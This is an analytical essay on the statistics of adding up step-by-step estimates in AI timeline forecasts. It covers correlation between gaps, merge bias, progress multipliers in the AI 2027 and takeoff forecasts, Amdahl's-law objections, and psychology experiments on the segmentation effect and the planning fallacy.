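The AI 2027 model sets the correlation between gaps at 0.7, between independence and perfect correlation, because Lifland and Jurkovic think the difficulties of achieving the different capabilities are probably correlated. In each run of the simulation, the program draws one number per gap from a multivariate normal distribution, which is a set of bell curves with specified correlations between them. It converts each number into a percentile and looks up the duration at that percentile of the gap's own distribution. This correlates the durations without changing any of the forecasters' individual intervals.

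Suppose that in one run the feedback-loops gap lands one standard deviation above its median, at the 84th percentile, or about 29 months. With a correlation of 0.7, the cost-and-speed gap in that run will be centred on 0.7 standard deviations above its own median, at the 76th percentile, or about 20 months. If the gaps were independent, it would be centred on its overall median of 6.9 months.

If the six gaps have a correlation of 0.7, as in the model, the same kind of approximation gives a median total of about 30 months. The median falls as the correlation rises, from around 40 months when the gaps are independent to 24.5 when they are perfectly correlated, while the mean stays at 68.

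Correlation also lengthens the tails. For independent gaps, the Schwartz–Yeh method gives an 80% interval of roughly 17 to nearly 130 months, compared with 4.3 to 151 months when the gaps move in perfect step. The lower end changes much more in relative terms. One very long gap is enough to make the total long, even without correlation, but a total of 4 or 5 months requires all six gaps to be short.

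Cost analysts usually describe the effect of correlation differently. GAO, the US government's audit office, advises in *Correlation between Cost Elements* that correlation matters at the 80th percentile but not as much around the 50th. In its example of an airframe's production cost, adding a correlation of 0.9 between related parts raised the 80th percentile by $24 million, but raised the median of $2.611 billion by only about $1 million.

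This advice doesn't carry over to AI timelines. Adding independent quantities tends to make the total's distribution more symmetric, which brings its median closer to its mean. Correlation weakens that effect. The weakening matters little if the median and mean are already close, as they presumably are for an airframe, but for Lifland's gaps the sum of the medians and the sum of the means differ by more than 40 months. A forecaster who wrongly treated such gaps as independent would put the median date too late and be too confident about it.

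Nobody can measure the correlation between steps that no AI system has yet completed. GAO notes that even cost estimators often have no data and rely on expert judgement. It cites academic suggestions for a default of 0.25, 0.45 or 0.63, and the 0.3 recommended in a US defence and space handbook. Lifland and Jurkovic's 0.7 is higher than all of these, but it applies to the bell curves behind the simulation. The correlation between the actual months for feedback loops and cost-and-speed is about 0.44, because a few extremely long draws weaken the straight-line relationship. Using 0.3 instead of 0.7 would raise the median total, perhaps by several months.

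### What counts as an inconsistent expert

An expert's median for the whole can be larger than the sum of their medians for the steps without being inconsistent. For example, an expert might give Lifland's six intervals, whose medians add up to 24.5 months, and separately estimate that crossing all six gaps will take 30 months. That estimate is about right if they think the gaps are correlated at 0.7. If they think the gaps are independent, an estimate of 42 months would be reasonable. An estimate of 24.5 months, equal to the sum, would be justified only if they think the gaps are perfectly correlated.

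The forecaster in the bug-report example has the opposite problem. The medians of her steps add up to 24 months, but she estimated 15 for the whole. Suppose each step's 80% interval runs from a third of its median to three times its median, as her interval for the first step did. The median total should then be 24 months if the steps' durations are perfectly correlated and about 30 if they are independent. Her estimate for the whole is therefore between nine and about 15 months shorter than her step estimates imply. Comparing the sum of the medians with the median for the whole understates any tendency to allot more time to the parts.

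A fair test needs each step's full distribution and the expert's view of how the steps' durations are correlated. The researcher can then simulate the total and compare it with the distribution the expert gave for the whole. Comparing means wouldn't require the correlations, but few people can estimate a mean directly, and the result would depend on the upper tails.

The expert and the researcher also have to agree on what a single number represents. Jørgensen's *The world is skewed* reports a survey of software professionals who had just estimated the work needed for four systems. When asked what their estimates meant, 37% said they meant the effort needed if nothing major, or almost nothing, went wrong. 27% meant the most likely effort, 9% meant a figure they were unlikely to exceed, and only 5% meant a value they were equally likely to exceed or stay under. The rest didn't know or chose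 another answer. If people's estimates for AI milestones vary in meaning in a similar way, some apparent inconsistency will come from comparing an optimistic estimate of the parts with a cautious estimate of the whole.

### Adding the most likely values

Asking how long each step will most likely take makes the shortfall worse, because the most likely value of a lognormal duration is below the median, which is below the mean. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a drive to work that most likely takes 30 minutes, with a median of 37 and a mean of 40. Over 200 trips, the most likely values add up to 6,000 minutes, the medians to 7,400 and the means to 8,000. When they simulated the 200 trips 1,000 times, the totals clustered around 8,000 minutes, and the lowest was well above 6,000.

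The drive is a mild case, because the times don't vary much. For Lifland's six gaps, the most likely values add up to only 4 months, about a sixth of the sum of the medians. The cost-and-speed gap has a median of almost 7 months, but its most likely value (the peak of its probability density) is about three weeks. An expert might not report so low a figure, since people asked for a most likely value may give something closer to the middle. A researcher who wants medians should therefore ask for them explicitly, for example as the duration that the step has an even chance of exceeding.

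The mistake is common. Jørgensen's *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates* reports that only two of 44 surveyed software companies made clear what their estimates meant and had a proper method for adding them.

Project planners sometimes estimate the mean with the PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) formula, which adds the minimum, four times the most likely value and the maximum, then divides by six. In an example from Jørgensen's slides, an activity with a low estimate of 45 hours, a most likely value of 50 and a high estimate of 150 has a mean of 66 hours. The formula assumes that the low and high estimates are absolute limits. If a planner enters 10th and 90th percentiles instead, Jørgensen says this doesn't affect the mean much but makes the uncertainty far too small. With AI gaps, the mean can also be far off. Entering the bounds and most likely value for cost-and-speed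 gives less than 9 months, compared with a true mean of 21.7.

### Dividing the work more finely

Dividing a project into more steps does not necessarily improve the estimate of its total duration. If the forecaster in the bug-report example adds half a month to each of her three steps to be safe, her total rises from 24 months to 25.5. If she first divides each step into four and then adds half a month to each piece, it rises to 30, even though she has learned nothing new about the work. Rounding every piece up to the next whole month would have a similar effect.

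Dividing a project into more subtasks can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Suppose a 24-month project has a standard deviation of 12 months. A planner divides it into 16 equal pieces of 1.5 months and gives each the same relative uncertainty as the whole, so each has a standard deviation of 0.75 months. If the errors are independent, the total's standard deviation is 0.75 × √16 = 3 months. If the pieces have a correlation of only 0.2, the total's standard deviation is 6 months. If a single cause, such as a shortage of computing power, delays every piece in proportion, it is still 12 months.

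Anderson and Cherwonik (1997), in *Cost Estimating Risk and Cost Estimating Uncertainty Guidelines*, show how easily an analyst can mistake this narrowing for real knowledge. They simulated the cost of a missile's guidance system from two parts, a seeker and a processor, with means of $16,270 and $16,830. The mean total was the sum of the two, $33,100. The standard deviations were $3,370 and $4,640, which add to $8,010, but the standard deviation of the total was only $5,710 because low draws for one part often offset high draws for the other. They concluded that the estimate becomes more precise as an analyst combines more cost elements. This holds when errors are independent, but an engineer who underestimates one part of a missile may well have underestimated the other for the same reason.

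When durations are skewed, treating the pieces as independent also moves the median. For example, Lifland's feedback-loops gap has a median of 6 months. If it is divided into four equal pieces, each has a median of 1.5 months and an interval of 0.2 to 11.25 months, so the medians still add up to 6. But if a simulation draws the four pieces independently, the median total is near 11 months by the Fenton–Wilkinson method, which tends to underestimate the median for distributions this wide. The forecast is now about five months longer without any new evidence about AI. Forecasters who divide a gap should therefore correlate the pieces strongly enough to reproduce the original interval, unless they have a specific reason to think the pieces' delays have different causes.

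## Steps that overlap in time or speed each other up

Adding up the durations of steps assumes that each step waits for the one before it, but many steps towards an AI milestone don't have to. A company might need a new training method, more chips, more electricity, fresh training data and a reliable way to grade the results, and it can work on all five at once. The milestone then arrives when the last one is ready, so the total time is the longest of the five durations, not their sum.

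Suppose each of the five steps has a 50% chance of being ready by the end of 2028, and the steps are independent. The chance that all five are ready by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For that chance to be 50%, each step would need about an 87% chance, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5. So a forecaster who gives 2028 as the median for the milestone because it is the median for every step will be much too early.

Correlation between steps brings the date forward. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of being on time and a single cause determines whether they all are, the chance that all five are ready is also 50%. If the bell curves behind the durations have a correlation of 0.5, that chance is one in six. If the five items are instead alternative routes and any one is enough, the fastest sets the date. Five independent routes with a 50% chance each give a 97% chance that at least one works in time.

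If the three steps in the bug-report example start together and each takes exactly its median time, the project takes 10 months. If instead their durations vary independently, each with an 80% interval from a third of its median to three times its median, the project has about a 22% chance of finishing within 10 months, and its median duration is about 16 months.

### PERT and merge bias

Project planners have long faced this problem. PERT, whose three-point formula for a single activity came up in the discussion of most likely values, is also a way to schedule a whole project. The textbook chapter *Advanced Scheduling Techniques* dates it to 1957, when it supported the US Navy's submarine building. A planner draws the activities as a network, with arrows showing which must finish before others can start, and gives each activity its expected duration. The sequence with the largest total duration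 is called the critical path, and its length is the planner's estimate for the project.

The estimate is too short whenever uncertain paths meet, an effect planners call merge bias. Suppose two teams work side by side, and each is equally likely to take 8 months or 12, independently of the other. Each has an expected duration of 10 months, so the critical-path estimate is 10 months. But the project must wait for the slower team. At least one team takes 12 months in three cases out of four, so the expected duration is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11 months. With ten such teams, it is almost exactly 12.

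The bias can't go the other way. In every possible future, the project takes at least as long as each team does, so its average duration is at least as long as each team's average, whether or not the teams' delays are correlated. Using means avoids the error for steps in sequence, but not for steps done in parallel.

Several early papers tried to reduce the error. Fulkerson (1962), in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, gave an estimate that is never worse than the one from expected durations, and usually much better, but it still underestimates the true expected duration. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, analysed the size and direction of the errors that the method's assumptions introduce. *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* (1967) gave two improved estimates, but both are also too low. Lindsey (1972), in *An Estimate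 of Expected Critical-Path Length in PERT Networks*, offered an estimate that is usually closer than Fulkerson's and can be too high or too low. A forecaster today can simply simulate the network, drawing a duration for every step and taking the latest finish wherever paths meet.

*A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* (1966) describes a second fault in the usual calculations, which can pick the wrong critical path. When all three steps in the bug-report example run at the same time, the 10-month step looks critical, but with the intervals above, it finishes last only about 46% of the time. Someone watching only that step for delays would be watching the wrong one more than half the time.

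Lifland and Jurkovic avoid merge bias by defining milestones that an AI can only reach in order, but the work toward those milestones may overlap. AI companies can train a system on long tasks, large codebases and vague instructions at the same time. If all seven of Lifland's gaps began closing at once, the date would depend on the one that took longest to close. That gap has a median of 18 months, while the seven medians add up to 42.5 months.

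Overlap would probably save less than this suggests. If the time-horizon gap is treated as lognormal like the others, the longest of the seven gaps has a median of about 23 months with the model's correlation of 0.7, and about 42 months if the gaps are independent. These figures are on the low side, because Lifland estimated each gap as what would remain after AI had closed the earlier ones, and some gaps would be longer if they all started together. The uncertain order of the work matters, but it doesn't justify shortening the forecast to the length of its longest step.

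### Converting months of progress into calendar time

The steps in a forecast can also affect one another's speed. An AI that can write month-long programs could help its developers build the next AI, so the later gaps might take less time. To account for this, Lifland and Jurkovic first add up the gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace. They then convert the total to calendar time with a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, researchers make five weeks' worth of unaided progress in one week.

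At a constant pace, the time needed is the distance divided by the speed. If the pace changes, the forecaster can split the distance into tiny pieces, divide each by the pace at that point and add the results:

T = ∫ dg / v(g)

Here g is the number of months of progress made so far, v(g) is the pace at that point as a multiple of the 2024 pace, and T is the calendar time. The integral runs from zero to G, the total distance.

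In a simplified version of Lifland's forecast, G is 42.5 months, the sum of his medians, and the multiplier rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5, his median for a superhuman coder. The steps would take about 39 months at a constant 1.1 and 5 months at a constant 8.5. With a rising multiplier, the total falls between those two figures and depends on how the multiplier rises.

Lifland and Jurkovic meant the extra speed from AI, the multiplier minus 1, to grow by a constant factor per month of progress. It starts at 0.1 and ends at 7.5, which is 75 times as much:

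v(g) = 1 + 0.1 × 75^(g/G)

T = G × [1 − ln(8.5/1.1) / ln 75] ≈ 22.4 months

Their code left out the subtraction of 1, so the whole multiplier grew by a constant factor:

v(g) = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^(g/G)

T = G × (1/1.1 − 1/8.5) / ln(8.5/1.1) ≈ 16.5 months

Both curves start and end at the same values, but the mistaken one rises much sooner. The table compares them at four points.

| Share of the 42.5 months completed | Intended multiplier | Multiplier as coded | Calendar months so far, intended | Calendar months so far, as coded |
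|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 | 20.3 | 14.8 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 22.4 | 16.5 |

With the intended formula, the first half of the progress takes 16 months and the second half just over 6, so most of the time passes while AI is still only a modest help. This also means that a large change in the final multiplier has a much smaller effect on calendar time. Raising it from 2.5 to 40, the ends of Lifland's 80% interval, shortens the total from about 30 months to 17.

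Unlike this case, the real model applies the multiplier only to software. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up in the same way. If the multiplier applies to half of progress, the final pace is (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75, and the simplified case takes about 27.6 months with the intended formula and 22.3 with the mistaken one.

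The full simulation also draws every gap and multiplier from a distribution, halves the growth of computing power from 2029, and slows the growth of the human research workforce from about 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic report that the bug made the model's median date for the superhuman coder about 9 months too early, somewhat more than the 5 or 6 months in the simplified versions.

This mistake was in converting the total of the gap estimates into a date, so checking the estimates could not have revealed it. An expert can judge all seven steps soundly and the date can still be wrong. When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, the change with the largest effect was again to the conversion. He modelled the diminishing returns to research effort more carefully, which added 8 months to the median. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the group behind AI 2027, puts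 the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the original April 2025 model did, in significant part because its assumed speed-ups before that point are smaller.

The conversion also changes how much a missing step would delay the milestone. The multiplier in the formula depends on the share of the total progress completed, so calendar time is proportional to the total progress required. In the simplified case, every extra month of progress adds about 0.53 calendar months. The 31 months that Newman's threshold of 100 person-years might add to the list would delay the milestone by about 16 months. But if those 31 months came at the end, when AI was already speeding progress up 8.5 times, they would take less than 4 months. Which figure is right depends on whether AI at a given level of ability helps its developers by the same amount regardless of how much work remains.

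### From the superhuman coder to superintelligence

The conversion has an even larger effect on what happens after the superhuman coder. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the companion to the timelines forecast, adds three more stages. The first ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. The second ends with a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at AI research. The third ends with artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

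For each stage, they estimate how long humans would take without AI help or more computing power to train AI. They then estimate the multiplier at each end and simulate the calendar time. The table gives their medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Stage ends with | Time with humans alone | Multiplier from start to end | Simulated calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of no time; otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
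| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04–56) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

The human-only medians add up to 118 years, but the forecast puts superintelligence in April 2028, 13 months after a superhuman coder in March 2027. The integral above reproduces most of this compression. It shortens the second stage from 19 years to 0.30 years and the third from 95 years to 0.16 years. The three calendar medians add up to about 9 months, four months less than the median for the whole period, because the medians of skewed durations don't add up to the median of their total.

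Kokotajlo and Lifland base the 4-year estimate for the first stage on three possible scenarios rather than a division of the work into subtasks. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. They give a 25% chance that it will lack some skills that take no more computing power to train, which they expect human engineers to add in 1 to 4 years. In the remaining 60% of cases, the missing skills need much more computing power or a scientific advance, which they guess would take 2 to 15 years.

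The 19 years depend on an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI research has accumulated about 10 years of effort by the time AI matches a typical researcher at a leading company, and that humans would need 5 more to reach the superhuman researcher. That multiplies the total effort by 1.5. They define the next jump as twice as large, so it has to multiply the effort by 1.5 twice:

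15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

If the first jump takes 10 years instead of 5, the effort doubles, and the next stage takes 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years, more than three times as long as it would have otherwise. Kokotajlo and Lifland build this dependence into the simulation. They extend the same reasoning to the last stage, which gives an upper bound of a million years, though they think that bound is probably too high.

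The early stages still affect the date most. Doubling the first stage from 4 human-only years to 8 would lengthen the calculated takeoff by about five months, while doubling the last from 95 to 190 would lengthen it by two. FutureSearch's forecasters predicted longer times for both of the stages they estimated, with medians of 0.55 years for the first and 1 year for the second.

### Amdahl's law

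Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole can go. If p is the share of the original time spent on that part, and the rest becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

If 10% of the work stays at its old speed and the other 90% becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes only about 9 times faster. No matter how much the 90% speeds up, the whole job can never become more than 10 times faster.

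In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman argues that AI research has many such parts. Researchers design and run experiments, but they also collect and clean data, build tests and manage training runs. In a comment, he imagines 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely helps with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed. Progress can then be at most 100 times faster, which would rule out multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

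The objection is much more serious for the takeoff forecast than for the superhuman coder forecast. One per cent of 42.5 months is less than two weeks, but one per cent of 118 years is about 14 months, which is longer than the whole takeoff in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the argument. They reply that the speed of today's subtasks doesn't limit the speed of the whole, because AI can change which work is worth doing. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of two. But progress can still be more than twice as fast if AI chooses better experiments, so that researchers learn five times as much from each one. They also say they have allowed for bottlenecks, since they expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times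 faster.

The example is sound, since the law applies to a fixed list of work and better choices shorten the list. It is less clear how far the example extends. Newman answers that overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each activity, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire long after it can implement experiments. Better choices would not obviously make up for slow work on tasks such as evaluating answers to subjective questions.

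Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied differently in a comment on Newman's essay. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher must by definition do the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, so it can't be badly behind at any activity that would hold the job up. Even if it were only as good as humans at Newman's ten activities, it would do them 30 times faster, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000.

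Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, while in the forecast the term covers everything that goes into building better models. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But he added that under the broader definition he might expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

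In terms of the integral, his objection now applies to g instead of v. If AI can't do some activity, a forecaster can either lower the multiplier or say that AI hasn't reached the milestone yet and lengthen the gap before it. The definitions in AI 2027 require the second. Amdahl's law then no longer undermines the multipliers, but the forecast depends more on the gaps before the superhuman coder and superhuman researcher, which AI has to cross while the multiplier is still low.

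Computing power could still limit progress under either approach, because an experiment that needs a week on a company's chips takes a week however fast the researcher thinks. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that making every researcher 30 times faster would make progress only 7 times faster, since each would have a thirtieth of the computing power for every hour of thought. They base this on a guess that research with a tenth of the computing power would go at 40% of its current speed. They lowered that figure from 60%, the median answer in an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, because work at leading companies probably depends more on computing power.

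Greenblatt agrees that this bottleneck could be very important. He thinks the forecast's multipliers are too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expects a slower takeoff. Newman would like someone to list all the activities involved in building a new model, so that forecasters could check which ones AI might fail to speed up. Lifland replied that he had spent a lot of time listing the subtasks of AI research while developing the scenario, and that thinking at a higher level had felt like a better use of time.

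## Experiments comparing the sum of the parts with the estimate of the whole

Newman wants to list every activity, while Lifland prefers to judge the work at a higher level. This choice would matter less if people reached the same total either way. Psychologists have tested whether they do, using office chores, shopping trips and short videos. In most of their direct comparisons, the estimates for the parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole.

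### What a valid test needs

The forecaster in the bug-report example gave 24 months for her three steps and 15 for the whole. Before calling her inconsistent, a researcher has to know that both answers concern the same outcome. If she imagined the first successful fix when she estimated the whole, but a year of reliable operation when she estimated the steps, her answers may be compatible. She must also have assumed the same conditions both times, such as a steady supply of chips, and the list of steps must include any waiting time between them.

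The researcher also needs numbers that can be added, such as means, or full ranges from which to simulate the total. Most psychologists ask for one number per task and add the answers. If those numbers are medians or most likely values, their sum tends to be too short, so adding them can't explain why the sums in these experiments are too long.

The order of the questions also matters. Someone who has just added 6, 10 and 8 to get 24 will find it hard to give 15 as her estimate of the whole, so she should make that estimate before she sees the sum.

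### Asking the same people or separate groups

Researchers can ask each person for both estimates, or ask one group to estimate the parts and another to estimate the whole. Either way, the log-ratio ln(sum/whole) is a convenient measure of the mismatch. It is zero when the two estimates agree, and it has the same magnitude whether the sum is twice the whole or half of it. If the sum is 25% longer than the whole, the log-ratio is ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223.

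Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 25% mismatch at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If each person gives both estimates, the sample size is

n = (2.8 × SD / 0.223)²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the log-ratio across people, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% threshold) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). With an SD of 0.7, the researcher needs about 78 people.

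With separate groups, differences between optimists and pessimists no longer cancel out. If the logarithms of people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the sample size is

n per group = 2 × (2.8 × 1 / 0.223)² ≈ 315

That is 630 people in all, eight times as many.

Both standard deviations are assumptions. An SD of 0.7 means that about two-thirds of people have a ratio of sum to whole within a factor of two of the typical ratio. People may be more consistent about easy tasks. In *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, Roy, Burns and Radzevick asked people how long they had just spent on short activities. The test statistics from their first two studies imply SDs of about 0.59 and 0.14, and at 0.59 a researcher would need only about 55 people. But people know far more about the length of a video they have just watched than anyone knows about the time to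 an AI milestone, so the larger assumed SD is safer for a survey of AI experts.

The drawback of the smaller sample is that a person's first answer influences the next. *Determiners of accuracy when making an expected duration estimation* (Forsyth, 2006) found that people allotted less time to a task right after estimating a similar but shorter one, and more right after estimating a similar but longer one. Even an unrelated task can have an effect. In *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration on estimating future task*, König, Wirz and colleagues had students build a LEGO bird and colour in a dinosaur, in either order. They asked half of the students how long the first task had taken, and those students underestimated the second task less than the others did.

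In their second study, Roy and colleagues measured how estimating the parts first affects the estimate of the whole. People who estimated the total length of three videos before estimating each one gave totals about 4% too low on average, while those who estimated the separate videos first gave totals about 16% too high. Starting with the total also led people to give shorter estimates for two of the three videos.

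Asking the same people both questions therefore probably draws their answers together and hides some of the inconsistency. Researchers can reduce the problem by randomizing the order of the questions and leaving a delay between them. They can also compare only each person's first answer, which amounts to a test with separate groups. But 78 people would make two groups of 39, and on the assumptions above, a test with groups that small would reliably detect only a mismatch of nearly 90%.

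### The segmentation effect

In *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, Forsyth and Burt (2006) gave 40 students two sets of three office tasks, each of which took a few minutes. The first set was proofreading three pages, delivering eight letters and phoning for a report on river conditions. The second was subtracting five bills from a balance, buying a chocolate bar and putting 20 job applications in alphabetical order. Half the students estimated a time for each task in the first set and a single time for the second set as a whole. The other half did the reverse. All the students then did the tasks while a researcher discreetly timed them.

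Forsyth and Burt repeated the experiment with 40 new students and tasks that took about 20 to 35 minutes each, such as proofreading 13 pages or sorting 100 job applications by year and name. The table gives the mean times in minutes. The actual times differ slightly between the two groups that did each set.

| Set of tasks | Sum of three estimates | Single estimate | Sum ÷ single | Actual time (group giving three estimates) | Actual time (group giving one) |
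|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: proofreading, letters, river report | 24.1 | 16.1 | 1.50 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Short: bills, chocolate bar, filing | 22.1 | 17.9 | 1.23 | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Long: proofreading, written report, phone numbers | 77.3 | 59.6 | 1.30 | 77.5 | 85.5 |
| Long: bills, filing, library search | 84.7 | 59.0 | 1.44 | 76.6 | 71.6 |

The sum was longer than the single estimate for all four sets, by 23% to 50%. The difference was statistically significant for every set except the second. (The 12.1 minutes in that row may be an error, because the published times for its three tasks add up to 14.8.)

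Only 20 students gave each estimate, but their answers varied much less than the sample-size calculation assumes, with implied standard deviations of roughly 0.25 to 0.6 on the log scale. With a standard deviation of 0.35, two groups of 20 give an 80% chance of detecting a mismatch of about 36%. The experiments were therefore large enough to detect the bigger differences in the table but could easily have missed the smallest.

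Forsyth and Burt later published three experiments, two of which may be the ones described here. In all three, people allotted significantly less time to a single task than to its subtasks combined, a result Forsyth and Burt named the segmentation effect. There seems to be no direct replication with larger groups.

The researchers first attributed the effect to rounding. In the experiment with short tasks, 73% of the estimates were round figures such as multiples of five, and just over half were exactly 5 or 10 minutes. Someone who expects an errand to take 4 minutes may write down 5, and if she estimates three errands separately, she has three chances to round up.

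Rounding to the nearest five minutes would not have produced the gap by itself. The first three tasks took 7.0, 4.2 and 3.9 minutes, which each round to 5 and sum to 15. Their total of 15.1 also rounds to 15. The students must also have overestimated, since they allotted an average of 9.1 minutes to the river report, which took 3.9. In the last of the three later experiments, people marked a point on a time line instead of writing a number. The parts still added up to more than the whole, so rounding probably isn't the explanation.

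An earlier experiment by Byram (1997), in which people estimated how long it would take to assemble a computer stand, doesn't show the effect. Forsyth and Burt quote median estimates of 60 minutes for the whole and 25, 15 and 15 minutes for its table, keyboard tray and monitor stand. The parts add up to 55 minutes, slightly less than the whole, and the assembly took 70.5 minutes on average. Medians need not add up, so a five-minute difference means little, but there is no sign of an excess like those in the table. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) counts Byram's work among the studies in which dividing a task failed to make predictions less optimistic.

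### When the longer total is the better one

In Forsyth and Burt's experiments, single estimates were more accurate than sums for short tasks but less accurate for long ones. For the short tasks, the single estimates were 11% and 40% too long, and the sums were too long by about 50% or more. For the long tasks, the single estimates were 18% and 30% too short, while one sum was almost exactly right and the other was 11% too long. Forsyth and Burt claim in their abstract that a single estimate improved accuracy in both experiments, which contradicts their figures for the long tasks.

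Roy and colleagues describe the same pattern in the later experiments. Adding up the parts produced longer estimates, which reduced the error when people would otherwise have underestimated the task but led to overestimates when they would have been about right.

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, despite knowing that similar tasks overran. Stuart's *Beware the Planning Fallacy* summarises a well-known 1994 study in which 37 psychology students predicted how long they would take to write their theses. On average, they predicted 27.4 days if everything went as well as it could and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55.5 days.

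Psychologists disagree about what causes the planning fallacy. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described it in 1979, thought that people imagine how the task in front of them will unfold and neglect how long similar tasks took. Another explanation is that people do use past experience but remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. König and colleagues describe a third, that people start from the length of an earlier task and adjust too little for the differences. If Kahneman and Tversky are right, listing the steps could make the problem worse, because it draws even more attention to the task itself. Wiese and colleagues cite evidence that asking people for a detailed plan can make their predictions even more optimistic.

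The planning fallacy is also much less common for short tasks. Forsyth and Burt grouped published comparisons of estimated and actual times by the length of the task. People had underestimated 10 of the 18 tasks that took less than an hour, 3 of the 4 that took between 2.4 and 16.8 hours, and 11 of the 13 that took between 1 and 55.5 days. In laboratory experiments by Handley and others, people usually overestimated, and they underestimated only when a longer task followed a much shorter one.

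Part of the difference comes from what people are predicting. Wiese and colleagues distinguish the time someone spends working on a task from the time at which she finishes it. The finishing time also depends on interruptions, competing work and procrastination, and people are more optimistic about it. Most of the office experiments measured working time, whereas AI timeline forecasts predict when a milestone will be reached. A forecaster who adds up the work in each step but omits the delays could get a sum that is longer than her estimate of the whole project and still too short.

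### Remembered durations

People planning their work may add a safety margin to each part to avoid running late. Roy and colleagues removed this motive by asking people how long past activities had taken. In their first study, 381 online participants listened to a song and a news report, with a questionnaire in between, then estimated the length of each part and of the whole session.

The median estimates for the parts add up to 11.0 minutes, almost the same as the median estimate of 10.9 minutes for the whole session. But the session also included about two minutes of instructions that belonged to none of the parts. Compared with the actual times, the sum was about 19% too long and the estimate for the session was about 15% too short. People may have left out the instructions when they estimated the session, so we can't tell from this study how much of the mismatch comes from estimating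 the parts separately.

The second study closed this loophole. Fifty-four students watched three science videos without a break, so the parts added up exactly to the total of 8 minutes 49 seconds. Their summed estimates were about 10% too long and their whole estimates about 5% too long. The difference was statistically significant but small. (In their general discussion, Roy and colleagues call the sum the shorter of the two, but their results show that it was longer.)

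In the third study, 59 students began with the middle-length video, and half of them learned its true length before estimating the others. The sum and the whole estimate did not differ significantly in either group. Roy and colleagues suggest that starting with the middle-length video may have made the separate estimates more consistent with the whole estimate.

A mismatch of 5% or less is far below the 23% to 50% in Forsyth and Burt's experiments. The students in these two studies were remembering instead of planning, and each student gave both kinds of estimate, one after the other. No experiment has varied these two conditions separately, so either could explain the better agreement.

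### Listing the parts without adding them

Psychologists call it unpacking when a forecaster lists the steps towards a milestone but still gives a single estimate for the whole. Experiments on unpacking show whether listing the steps changes the estimate by itself, but they don't compare that estimate with the sum of separate estimates for each step.

The idea comes from support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 to explain how people judge probabilities. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas illustrate it in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* with the probability that someone will die from disease. People think of a few typical causes, such as cancer and heart attacks, and judge how much support these provide. If the question also names diabetes, influenza and pneumonia, people may consider causes they would have neglected, which raises their estimate.

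In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested how unpacking a task, or listing its parts, affects estimates of how long it will take. They asked people how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping, and those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer estimates. Wiese and colleagues report that unpacking also made predictions less biased in Kruger and Evans's studies, but that it helped less when a task had few components.

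A list can shorten an estimate too. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry. Students who saw no list answered 8.5 minutes on average. When the question mentioned adding italics and bold "among other things", the average fell to 6.2 minutes. When it mentioned inserting special phonetic characters instead, the average rose to 12.7 minutes. After an adjustment for computer skills, only the fall was statistically significant.

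Their explanation is that a list narrows people's attention to what it names, so naming something quick makes the whole task seem quick. Earlier researchers had found the same effect with probabilities. People thought death from disease was less likely if the question named pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before adding "any other disease".

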